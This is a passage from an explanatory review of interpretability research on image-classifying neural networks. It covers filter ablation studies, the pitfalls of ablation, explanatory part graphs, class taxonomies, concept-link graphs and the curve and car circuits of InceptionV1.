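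They also tested whether the concepts a filter responds to predict which class loses the most accuracy when the filter is switched off. They trained a simple classifier on the filters of three AlexNets and tested it on those of two others. Given only a filter's overlap scores with Network Dissection's concepts, the classifier predicted the correct class 38.7% of the time. It was wrong in most cases but far better than guessing among 365 classes, so the labels carry information about what the network uses a filter for.

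The two groups agree about overall accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, too, switching off the more selective filters reduced it less. This makes sense because a bed filter helps with a handful of scenes, while a filter for a common texture or colour may help a little with all of them. The groups disagree about whether to count the loss in overall accuracy or the loss per class. The loss per class seems more relevant to explaining decisions, because a decision concerns one picture and usually only a few plausible labels.

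But Zhou and colleagues' result is weaker than their best examples suggest. In their review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out that the correlation between a filter's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy its removal caused for any class had a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective filters were critical for a class, but many others were unimportant. Even removing the bed filter probably didn't change the outcome for most bedroom photographs, so the network must also have relied on other evidence.

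How much a class depends on one filter also varies with the training method. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout in conv5, which switches off a random half of the layer's filters at every training step. In this network, the largest drops in class accuracy from removing a single conv5 filter were much smaller, and Network Dissection identified far fewer interpretable filters in that layer. Overall accuracy was only 2 points lower.

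### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a filter that its other weights rely on. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective filters in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. They changed it to

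```
loss = classification error − α × (mean class selectivity)
```

A negative α penalises selective filters and a positive α rewards them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting. The table shows some of their results for ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| α | Mean class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
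| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from normal |

Accuracy fell below normal only when selectivity dropped to about 0.10 or less. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network lost about 2 points when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of normal. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting, and with α = 5 the accuracy of ResNet18 fell to about 25%.

The penalty could simply move selectivity from single filters to combinations of filters. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sums of responses with the highest selectivity. These sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, so selectivity had not simply moved, except perhaps in the last two convolutional layers, where the sums stayed about as selective as before. This is unsurprising so close to the output, which has to separate the classes, but most of the evidence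 for useful object filters also comes from these two layers.

The experiment is good evidence that networks can classify images well without class-selective filters. The penalty also discourages filters for parts that a few classes share, such as wheels, since these score high on selectivity when there are 200 classes. But a normally trained network may still use its selective filters, and removing them after training could hurt its accuracy because it never learned to classify without them.

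Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked class selectivity while training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four main stages of the network during the first pass through the data. It fell again within a few passes in the first three stages but stayed high in the last. After training, removing the most selective filters did less damage than removing filters at random in the first three stages, but more in the last.

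A strong penalty on selectivity in the first three stages lowered the final accuracy if it applied from the beginning, but had little effect if it started after the first pass. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective filters in the early and middle layers are left over from a brief phase in which they helped the network learn. Even then they were not essential, because networks slowly recovered if the penalty ended after the first few passes. The difference between stages partly reconciles the earlier results. The negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found came mostly from early layers, while the bed and waterfall filters were in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. But Morcos and colleagues also found that selective filters in later layers were no more important to overall accuracy than others, which this difference doesn't explain.

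### Removing filters in groups

Because a class may depend on several filters, later studies removed them in groups. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They first removed each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer separately and ranked them by how much the accuracy for one class fell. They then used the ranking to choose groups of filters to remove. To avoid selecting filters by luck, they ranked them on training images and measured the effect of removing the groups on new images.

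The four most important filters for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The next table shows the effect of removing groups of filters on two tasks: telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where chance is 50%, and naming the right scene out of 365, where chance is 0.27%.

| Filters removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
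| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class reduced its two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. But the two-way test is fairly easy, because most other scenes look nothing like a ski resort. Twenty filters may not be enough to distinguish a ski resort from a similar scene, such as a ski slope.

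Bau and colleagues also found that filters that ranked among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than filters that ranked that high for one class or none. This suggests that filters with nameable concepts do contribute to classification. Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a filter represents a concept, since a tree filter can be useful for dozens of scenes.

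In the ski resort experiment, Bau and colleagues chose filters by how much damage their removal caused and looked at the labels afterwards. People can connect almost any object to a scene, so it is weak evidence that snow and mountains seem relevant to a ski resort. A more demanding test is to choose filters by their label and predict the damage, which Bau and colleagues did with a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 filters that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left the buildings intact, and the network filled in the walls behind the trees. Forcing 20 door filters to respond strongly added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky.

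*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports a similar test, which silenced the units that responded selectively to faces in an image-recognition network. The more strongly an image activated these units, the more the network's recognition of it suffered, with a correlation of −0.61. Silencing the face units in the first five layers also weakened the response to faces in the sixth. This is direct evidence that later layers build on similar responses in earlier ones. Labelling each layer separately can't provide such evidence.

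Removing filters one at a time can still miss important ones that duplicate each other. Suppose that either of two filters is enough to raise accuracy by 10 points. Removing one changes nothing because the other remains, so both appear useless. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, address this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward. A filter's Shapley value is how much it raises accuracy when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the filters to an empty network. Whichever of the two filters is added first contributes 10 points and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 5.

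Ghorbani and Zou studied Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters. That is far too many to try every order, so they estimated the filters' values by sampling. Removing the 10 most valuable filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. Many of the most valuable filters were in early layers and responded to simple features such as white areas or vertical stripes. This fits Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing filters from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones.

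They also searched for filters that mattered to one class but not to the whole network. For "zebra", one such filter responded to diagonal stripes. For "dumbbell", one responded to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with bare arms, presumably because people in the training photographs were often lifting the weights. If so, the network had learned to use a spurious cue. Labelling the filter would have shown that it responds to arms, but not that the network relies on it to recognize dumbbells.

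### What the damage can prove

When a filter is switched off, a drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than no drop. *Conditional Co-Ablation* and *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, both from 2026, describe the problem in transformers, the type of network behind language models. When researchers remove one component, later components respond differently and partly restore the output, which is known as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* warns that ablation can therefore underestimate a component's importance and also misidentify its function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses self-repair by first removing the main components and then testing which of the others have become important.

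*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some networks with redundant components, removing any one component never changes the answer, but replacing its response with its response to another input does. A filter may therefore carry enough information to decide the label even if removing it does no harm.

Ablation can also exaggerate a filter's importance, because the later layers receive combinations of responses that never occurred in training. Suppose a bed filter and a pillow filter nearly always respond together. If the bed filter is set to zero, the next layer receives strong evidence of pillows and none of beds. Some of the resulting errors may come from this unusual combination rather than from the missing information about beds.

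*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related intervention, which replaces a filter's response to one image with its response to another. Suppose the natural responses of two filters lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless if the later layers ignore them, and "pernicious" if they activate pathways that are normally inactive. An experiment can then appear to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason.

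The choice of replacement value therefore matters, and researchers disagree about it. Ghorbani and Zou set a filter to its average response, to keep the typical level of the signal. Morcos and colleagues found that this did more damage than setting it to zero, perhaps because many filters already output zero for most images. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that replacing responses with zero and replacing them with responses from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. But the choice doesn't always change the conclusion. In a language model studied in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the neurons for one kind of task hurt performance on that kind of task the most with each of three replacement methods.

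A control for the size of the disturbance would help separate the two effects. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced the output of whole blocks of layers with its average. They then made a change of exactly the same size in the same place, but shuffled it across the channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision network, which combines two kinds of layer, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost the same amount. In the transformer DeiT-Small, removing blocks lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled changes did, so the control can detect a real contribution.

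Removing all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision lowered its score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. In the control, shuffled changes to the same blocks had a combined effect of at most 2.5 times the sum of their separate effects. Kousar and Zia conclude that tests on single blocks understate what groups of blocks contribute. These blocks are much larger than the filters of a convolutional network, so the figures don't apply directly to filters, but the same control would work for them.

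Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures, which was a partial control of this kind because it disturbed the layer too, though not necessarily by the same amount. The pattern of errors is better evidence that the bed filter matters because it detects beds. A general disturbance could lower accuracy, but it would be unlikely to lower it most for youth hostels and bedrooms.

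## A graph of object parts drawn from the filters of VGG-16

Ablation can show that a network relies on a bed filter, but not how the network builds that filter from simpler ones. In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) studied this by tracing links between layers within VGG-16 and within three other networks. They observe that a filter in a late layer often responds to several parts of an object, such as the head and the neck of a horse. Their method therefore splits each filter into "part patterns" and links every pattern to patterns in the layer above. They call the result an explanatory graph and present it as the knowledge hierarchy hidden inside the network.

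The graph is also meant to cover a filter's weaker responses, which Network Dissection leaves out. If a filter responds strongly to heads and weakly to necks, the graph can include a separate pattern for each.

### Splitting a filter by position

When a photograph of a horse passes through the network, one filter's feature map may peak in several places, some on parts of the horse and others on the background. The method has no labels for the parts, so it sorts the peaks by position. It assumes that if a peak marks a real part, other filters will respond to neighbouring parts, and the distances between them will stay about the same from one horse to the next. For example, an ear will be close to a face wherever it appears in the picture.

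Each part pattern is a node in the graph. For VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues used the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth of its thirteen convolutional layers. They gave each filter 40 nodes in the lower two layers and 20 in the upper two. Each of these four layers has 512 filters, so the graph has 61,440 nodes. One of their stated aims was to find out how many patterns a filter encodes, but the method can't measure this directly because they fixed the number of nodes per filter in advance.

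The method treats a filter's response at a position as a number of observations there, so a response of 3 counts as three observations and a negative response as none. It then fits a mixture model, which explains the observations as coming from several sources. For a filter with N nodes, the probability of an observation at position p is

```
P(p) = [ P(p | node 1) + ... + P(p | node N) + P(p | noise) ] / (N + 1)
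```

The position of each node depends on the nodes it has links to in the layer above. Suppose node V usually lies at μ_V and a linked node U usually lies at μ_U. If the method has found U at position p_U in the current image, it expects V at

```
p_U + (μ_V − μ_U)
```

The probability of finding V falls off around this point in a Gaussian, or bell curve. The prediction depends only on the displacement between the two nodes, so it moves with the animal. Each node has 15 such links, and the method takes the geometric mean of their bell curves. The noise term belongs to a dummy node, which has the same small value, 0.1, at every position. It accounts for any response that no part pattern predicts well.

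For example, take a filter with two nodes, one for the head of a horse and one for the neck. Both have a link to a single node in the layer above, which marks the front half of the horse. To keep the arithmetic short, measure positions in steps along one line and give each bell curve a standard deviation of one step. The front-half node usually lies at 10, the head at 7 and the neck at 12. In a new photograph the horse stands further to the right, and the front-half node lies at 14. The head should then be at 14 + (7 − 10) = 11 and the neck at 14 + (12 − 10) = 16. Suppose the filter responds at positions 11, 17 and 3:

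| Position of response | Head | Neck | Noise | Share of each source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.399 | 0.000 | 0.1 | 80% head, 20% noise |
| 17 | 0.000 | 0.242 | 0.1 | 71% neck, 29% noise |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.1 | 100% noise |

Each share is the source's value divided by the sum of the row. The method has separated the head from the neck and discarded the third response as background, although its only information about what a head looks like is that this filter responds to it. The nodes have no names, and a person would add the labels "head" and "neck" afterwards.

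The method still has to learn the usual positions and the links. It begins with the top layer, whose nodes have usual positions in the image because there is no layer above them. It then works downwards one layer at a time, starting each layer from random positions and repeating two steps 20 times. In the first step, it divides the responses in all the training images among the nodes, as in the table, and moves each node's usual position towards the responses assigned to it. The neck response at 17 was one step to the right of the prediction, so it pulls the neck's usual position to the right from 12. In the second step, the method links each node to the 15 nodes in the layer above that make the observed responses most probable.

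### Steady positions, pure parts and three marked heads

If a node always marks the same part, its distance from other parts of the animal should change little between images. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, give the example of a shoulder detector, which should stay a steady distance from the head. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a measure called location instability. They used bird photographs from the CUB collection, in which people have marked the head, back and tail. For each node, they measured the distance to each landmark as a fraction of the image's diagonal, took the standard deviation across images, and averaged the three results. For comparison, they treated the strongest response of each ordinary filter as a part detection.

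| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VAE-GAN encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw filters | 0.1398 | 0.1328 | 0.1346 | 0.1944 |
| Graph nodes | 0.0638 | 0.0848 | 0.0858 | 0.1066 |

The last network is the part of an image generator that converts images into a compact code. The figures for VGG-16 correspond to a variation of about 20 pixels for the nodes and 44 for the filters in an image 224 pixels square.

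The improvement is large, but the learning procedure favours nodes with steady positions relative to other nodes, and the test measures something close to that steadiness. The comparison also used the 500 highest-scoring nodes, fewer than 1% of those in the graph, against the 500 most active filters, more than a tenth of all the filters in VGG-16. It lacks a useful baseline, a detector that ignores the image and always returns the centre. If the birds fill their pictures in similar poses, the distance from the centre to the head would also be fairly steady.

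Human ratings avoid part of this problem because they depend on what the highlighted regions show. For each node in the second layer of the graph, raters looked at the strongest detections that together made up 30% of the node's total score and counted how many showed the same part. By this measure, the nodes were purer than the raw filters. To make the comparison fairer, Zhang and colleagues also averaged over only as many nodes as there were filters. But they chose the 512 highest-scoring nodes out of 20,480, so that average describes the best nodes, not typical ones.

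The third test used the nodes to find the heads of animals after people had marked the head in only three images. The method picked out nodes that scored highly near each marked head and recorded their positions relative to it. In a new image, it used the positions of these nodes to estimate where the head was. On the CUB birds, the average error (a normalised distance) was 0.0862, against 0.2333 for the best rival in the main comparison, which selects whole filters to represent parts. Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector, had a much larger error of 0.4131 or more, but three examples are very few for training a detector.

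In a separate table, an earlier method that uses the marked parts to choose its patterns came closer to the graph's accuracy than the other rivals did, with an error of 0.0915 on the birds. On six kinds of animal from the Pascal VOC collection, the two methods had nearly equal errors, 0.1765 and 0.1767. Both use the same procedure to combine patterns into a head detector, which may account for much of their advantage over the other rivals.

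*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), a longer version of the work, adds a stricter test that requires the predicted region to overlap the head by at least half. Across 30 kinds of animal, the graph located 39.1% of heads, compared with 31.9% for Fast R-CNN. Fast R-CNN was better for some animals, such as tigers (65.8% against 49.5%). Zhang and colleagues explain that their method finds the centre of a part but doesn't estimate its size.

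Together, the ratings and the head test are reasonable evidence that the feature maps contain information about parts, and that splitting filters makes it easier to extract. The method is also practical, since marking three heads takes almost no work.

### Is it the network's own hierarchy?

It is much less clear whether the graph describes how VGG-16 itself combines parts into objects. Its links are based on where the filters respond and don't take into account the weights that connect them. A horse's ears are always close to its face, so an ear pattern and a face pattern can be linked even if the weight between their filters is zero. Other researchers have read a hierarchy directly from the weights, for example with the car detectors in a network called InceptionV1, but the explanatory graph provides no such evidence. It also skips the eleventh layer, which everything from the tenth has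 to pass through.

The method's treatment of noise may also make the hierarchy look tidier than it is. Any response without a steady position relative to the layer above goes to the dummy node, even if the network uses it. This excludes much of what filters respond to, including backgrounds and the textures that can cover any part of an animal. Texture filters are common even in AlexNet's later layers, so the method could be excluding a substantial share of responses. These could include responses to spurious cues, such as the grass behind sheep. Some of the same researchers had found that a network can rely on such cues, using hair to decide whether a face is smiling.

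Zhang and colleagues also used unusual networks. They took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and trained all its convolutional layers further to tell a single category of animal from background images, using photographs cropped to the animal. A network that only has to separate birds from backgrounds may rely on different features from one that has to choose among 1,000 classes, many of them birds. Cropping also puts the parts of each animal in roughly similar places, which helps a method that depends on position. Neither version of the work reports a control graph drawn from an untrained network, which would show how much of the structure comes from the photographs alone, since even random filters respond to edges and animals have edges in regular places.

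The main limitation is that no experiment tests whether the links, or the patterns they connect, affect the classification. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept only the responses that belonged to the top 10% of patterns in an image, set the rest to zero, and used a second network to reconstruct a picture from what remained. The animal was still visible, but the background and small details had largely gone. They could have passed the same reduced feature maps through the remaining layers of VGG-16 to see whether it still classified the animal correctly. Removing those patterns and keeping the rest would have tested whether the classification depends on them.

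In the shorter paper, they accept that the graph does not accurately reconstruct the network's knowledge. In the longer version, they call it "just a rough representation of CNN knowledge" and add that texture patterns remain difficult to separate. Their evidence best supports reading the graph as a map of which parts tend to appear together, and where, based on the network's filters.

### Kinds of things instead of parts of things

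Researchers who study these networks also use "hierarchy" for categories, such as a German shepherd being a kind of dog, which is a kind of mammal. A network could learn this hierarchy without learning a hierarchy of parts, in which an ear is part of a head, or the reverse.

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) looked for a hierarchy of classes in the mistakes of networks trained on ImageNet, in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* They tabulated how often each network confused each pair of classes and sorted the classes by similarity. More than 98% of the errors fell within two blocks, one for natural things such as animals and plants and one for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. If the blocks were equal in size and the errors random, about half would fall within them. Each block contained smaller blocks of the same kind. This grouping matches WordNet, the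 database of English nouns arranged by meaning from which ImageNet takes its classes. The networks had received no information about these groups in training.

The grouping also appeared in the layers. Early layers developed filters that could separate broad groups quite well after a few passes through the training data, while later layers needed many more passes to develop filters that separate single classes. This fits Zeiler and Fergus's observation that early feature maps settle first. It also means that later layers make finer distinctions in the hierarchy of classes, even though they represent larger and more complex things in the hierarchy of parts.

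However, confusions are weak evidence of a taxonomy inside the network. Two breeds of terrier look alike, so any classifier that depends on appearance will confuse them more often than it confuses a terrier with a lorry. Early layers might also separate animals from artefacts by simple cues, such as fur or straight edges, without representing the concept of an animal. When Alsallakh and colleagues redesigned a network to take account of the class hierarchy, its top-5 error (how often the correct class is missing from its five best guesses) fell by more than a third. This shows that networks benefit from being given a taxonomy, but not how much of it an ordinary network uses.

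Later work extracts the taxonomy from the filters instead of the mistakes. In 2023, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, averaged each filter's response over its feature map and calculated how strongly it correlated, across test images, with the responses of other filters and with the network's outputs. They kept correlations above 0.3 as links, turned the resulting graph into a list of numbers for each class, and repeatedly merged the closest classes into clusters. Finally, they matched the clusters to WordNet categories with the score

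```
F = 2 × (members of the category in the cluster) / (size of cluster + size of category)
```

A cluster of 10 classes that contains 8 of 12 dog breeds, for example, scores 16/22 = 0.73 for "dog".

They also checked whether classes that are close in WordNet are close in the network. For VGG-16, the correlation was about 0.1 after training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and about 0.45 after training on ImageNet. The highest value, 0.61, came from a ResNet-152 with extra branches trained explicitly on the broader categories. As a control, which the work on the explanatory graph lacks, they also tested an untrained VGG-16. It produced the worst taxonomy, so training contributes something beyond what the architecture and the images provide.

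The numbers depend on the method as well as the network. For an ordinary ResNet-152, the correlation was 0.43 with one way of turning the graph into numbers and 0.54 with another. A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned badly, because WordNet groups things by meaning, and things with related meanings can look very different. Like the links in the explanatory graph, these links are correlations. *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) groups filters by the WordNet relations between their concepts and reports that these groups are important for the network's performance on related tasks.

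### Cutting the links in ConceptFlow

Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptFlow*, also studied how simple concepts lead to complex ones, and tested the links between them by removing those links. They used two networks small enough to label every concept by hand. One had three convolutional layers and decided whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, with 99.6% accuracy. The other had five layers and decided whether an animal was a carnivore or a herbivore, with 83.9% accuracy. They labelled 21 concepts for the digits, on three levels: strokes, shapes made of strokes, and digits. For the animals they labelled 49 concepts on four levels, from colours to species.

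To find out what a filter encodes, the method generates a picture of the pattern the filter has learned, lays it over an input image and passes the result through the network. A module at the end, trained on the concepts, then scores how relevant each concept is. Repeating this for many images gives each filter a series of scores for each concept. If the scores for "cornered shape" in one filter rise and fall with the scores for "digit 7" in a filter of the next layer, the method links them. In the digit network, one chain led from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape" and on to "digit 7".

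This chain is consistent with a hierarchy, but the correlation alone can't establish one. Images of a 7 contain a corner, so the two scores will rise together whether or not the network uses the corner to recognise the 7. The scores also come from the end of the network, after all its layers have processed the altered image, so they describe the filter only indirectly. Most connected pairs of filters also had links in both directions, whereas a simple hierarchy would only have links from simpler concepts to more complex ones. Mu and colleagues suggest that this exchange refines the features, but the links could also run both ways simply because a correlation has no direction.

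Their pruning experiment is more informative. They set the weights between linked filters to zero, starting with the strongest links. In the digit network, accuracy barely changed at first but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when they had removed nearly 30% of the weights. When they instead removed weights between unlinked filters, accuracy was still about 60% after they had removed nearly 95% of those weights. This is causal evidence that the linked weights together matter more to the output than the others.

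The result for the animal network was less clear. Removing linked weights did not cause the steepest fall in accuracy, but it eventually lowered accuracy to about 40%, while the other kinds of pruning stopped at about 60%. Mu and colleagues argue that a result worse than guessing shows damage to the network's "essential semantic structures". But the pruned networks may simply have stopped distinguishing the animals. The two answers occur in a ratio of about 6 to 4, so always giving the more common answer scores about 60%, and always giving the rarer one scores about 40%.

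Even for the digits, the experiment doesn't show that the links carry the concepts they are named after. The linked weights may be larger than average or belong to more active filters, in which case removing them would do more damage whatever they encode. Mu and colleagues also compared their method with removing weights by size alone, but without matching the size of the disturbance, which Kousar and Zia did for blocks of layers. A more specific test would be to cut the links from "cornered shape" to "digit 7" and check whether the network can no longer recognise 7s but still recognises other digits.

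### Concepts that raise or lower other concepts

The inter-layer concept graph in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) comes closer to testing individual links. Its nodes are concept directions rather than filters, because a single filter often responds to several unrelated concepts. For each layer, Kim and colleagues collect the responses of all the filters at 50,000 positions, one per image, sort them into clusters, and use the centre of each cluster as a concept direction. They can then describe the responses to a new image as a weighted sum of a few concepts.

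To find the links, they feed this weighted sum into the network's own layers and measure how closely the output of a later layer matches a concept there. They then estimate how much each earlier concept, or parent, contributed to the later one, its child. After comparing several methods, they chose integrated gradients, which increases all the parents together from zero to their actual strength and averages the effect of small changes along the way. Suppose there is one parent, and the child's score stays at zero until the parent reaches a strength of 1, then rises by one for every further unit. At a parent strength of 3, the score is 2. Multiplying 3 by the slope there, 1, would give a contribution of 3, which is too high. The average slope between 0 and 3 is 2/3, and 3 × 2/3 gives the correct value of 2.

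These links come from the computation between the two layers, unlike those in the explanatory graph and ConceptFlow. Kim and colleagues also tested them by intervening in ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images. They deleted a child concept's parents one at a time, starting with the one estimated to contribute most, and measured how well the later layer still matched the child. The match fell faster when they ordered the parents by integrated gradients than when they used other methods. When they instead added the parents one at a time, the match sometimes rose above its normal level before the last ones were added, because some parents suppress the child.

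This is good evidence that the strongest links are causal, at least in the simplified version of the network that the concepts describe. The simplification is considerable, since in the layers with reported figures, the weighted sum differed from the true responses by between 37% and 69% of their size. The graph omits whatever the network computes from the missing part.

The experiment also measures the effect on the child concept, not on the label. To connect the graph to a label, Kim and colleagues estimate how much each concept contributes to the score for that class. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tiger cat as a boxer dog. The graph shows two competing routes, one from the lower half of the picture through concepts such as "striped feline face" to "tiger cat", and one from the upper half to "boxer". In another example, slightly altering the pixels changed the label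 from "border collie" to "sea slug", apparently through a concept for black and white stripes that normally responds to the dog's fur. Both explanations are plausible, but Kim and colleagues evaluated these cases only qualitatively. If the first explanation is correct, deleting the boxer concepts should change the label to "tiger cat", and deleting other concepts of similar strength should not.

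## Curve and car detectors in InceptionV1

The weights between two layers determine how much each earlier filter raises or lowers a later one. The part graph of VGG-16 leaves out these weights, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) focuses on them. It studies InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, and uses "circuit" to mean a group of filters and the weights that connect them.

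Once researchers know what the filters in two neighbouring layers respond to, the weights between them should show how the network builds the later filters from the earlier ones. Olah and colleagues were surprised by how orderly many of these weights were.

### From edges to curves

InceptionV1 starts with three ordinary convolutional layers. Nine "mixed" layers follow, each of which runs filters of several sizes in parallel branches. The best-studied circuit leads to ten filters in the second mixed layer, mixed3b, that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each filter responds most strongly to a different orientation.

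The circuit begins with edge filters in the first layer, which typically respond only if the dark part is on one particular side. Filters in the second layer add up pairs of these with opposite signs, so they respond whichever side is dark. In the third layer, edges in a row combine into lines, and short edges at gradually changing angles combine into tiny curves. The first mixed layer, mixed3a, has larger curve filters, but they also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way. The ten filters in mixed3b combine these early curves with lines and don't have this flaw.

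For the last of these steps, the weights between an early curve filter and a later one form a 5 by 5 grid. If both prefer curves that arch upwards, the grid might look like this (the numbers are invented):

```
-1  -1  -1  -1  -1
-1   3   3   3  -1
 3  -1  -1  -1   3
-1  -1  -1  -1  -1
-1  -1  -1  -1  -1
```

Suppose the early filter outputs 1 wherever it finds a short piece of curve, and 0 elsewhere. An arch that follows the positive weights produces a sum of 5 × 3 = 15. If the early filter also responded all along a straight line through the second row, the sum would be 3 × 3 − 2 = 7. Adding a bias of −10 and applying the ReLU would give 5 for the arch and 0 for the line.

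The real weights follow this pattern. Early curve filters with a similar orientation have positive weights along the path of the larger curve, and those that face the opposite way have negative weights. This probably explains why the later filters no longer respond to opposite-facing curves. For a later filter with a different orientation, the pattern rotates to match. This regularity would be hard to explain if the filters detected something that only tends to occur with curves.

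The account leaves things out. The branch with these filters first compresses its input into a few maps and then applies the 5 by 5 weights. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores a ReLU between them. They also don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

A circuit for dog heads spans four layers. It has separate sets of filters for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each set inhibits the other. Later filters add the two sets together and respond to a head facing either way. In filters for a head with a neck, the weights for the head are positive only on the side where the head should be. This is evidence that the network combines parts according to their positions, at least for dogs, rather than responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

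### Evidence for the curve detectors

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the ten filters detect curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues carried out most of the detailed tests in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

| Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images optimised to activate a filter | Curves, even when the procedure rewards variety |
| Photographs that activate it | Clear curves at strong responses, flatter or tilted ones at weaker responses |
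| Drawn curves | Responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average |
| Rotated photographs | As one filter's response fades, the filter for the next orientation takes over |
| Weights from the layer below | Lines and smaller curves, arranged along the curve |
| Weights to the layer above | Connections to filters for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes |
| Weights set by hand | Responses similar to those of the learned filters |

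The last of these is the most demanding. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, without any training, following the rules they had found in InceptionV1. Its curve filters responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations in roughly the same way as the learned ones. This would be unlikely if their account of the weights were seriously wrong. But a match on drawn curves can't show whether the small weights they left out matter for photographs.

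The results for photographs were less clear. For one of the ten filters, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing the filter's responses. The strongest responses reliably came from curves. However, the filter responds at only about 11% of positions, mostly weakly, and most images labelled as curves seemed to produce little or no response. The team attribute this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

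They also weighted each response by its size and frequency to estimate its share of the filter's total output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed, which the team found by tracing the response back to the layer below. The name "curve detector" therefore fits the filter's strong responses much better than its weak ones, and the names from Network Dissection have the same problem.

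The filters are also fragile. Barely visible changes to the angle or radius of a drawn curve could shift their response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues suspect that more general changes to the pixels could shift it even more.

Even with these reservations, the curve detectors are probably the best evidence that a convolutional network builds more complex concepts out of simpler ones. The weights show that the later filters take the outputs of the earlier ones as input, which labels and correlations can't show. But the seven arguments extend only to the next layer, so they don't show how much the curves contribute to the label of a particular photograph.

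### Cars, dogs and superposition

In mixed4c, a later layer, one filter responds to cars. It combines filters for windows, car bodies and wheels from the layer below, a literal example of detecting an object from its parts. The weights for windows are positive at the top of the grid and those for wheels at the bottom, so a picture with the wheels above the windows should activate the filter much less, which researchers can test.

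The next layer has no such filter for cars and spreads the response to them over several filters that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it explains many polysemantic filters, such as one in mixed4e that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthetic images for this filter contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a subtle property that cats and cars share, although researchers dispute how far to trust such images.

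Superposition lets a layer represent more concepts than it has filters. Suppose filter A responds to terriers and filter B to poodles, and both also respond to cars. The last three columns of the table show three filters in the next layer, after the ReLU:

| Picture | A | B | A − B | B − A | A + B − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
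| Terrier and poodle in the same place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

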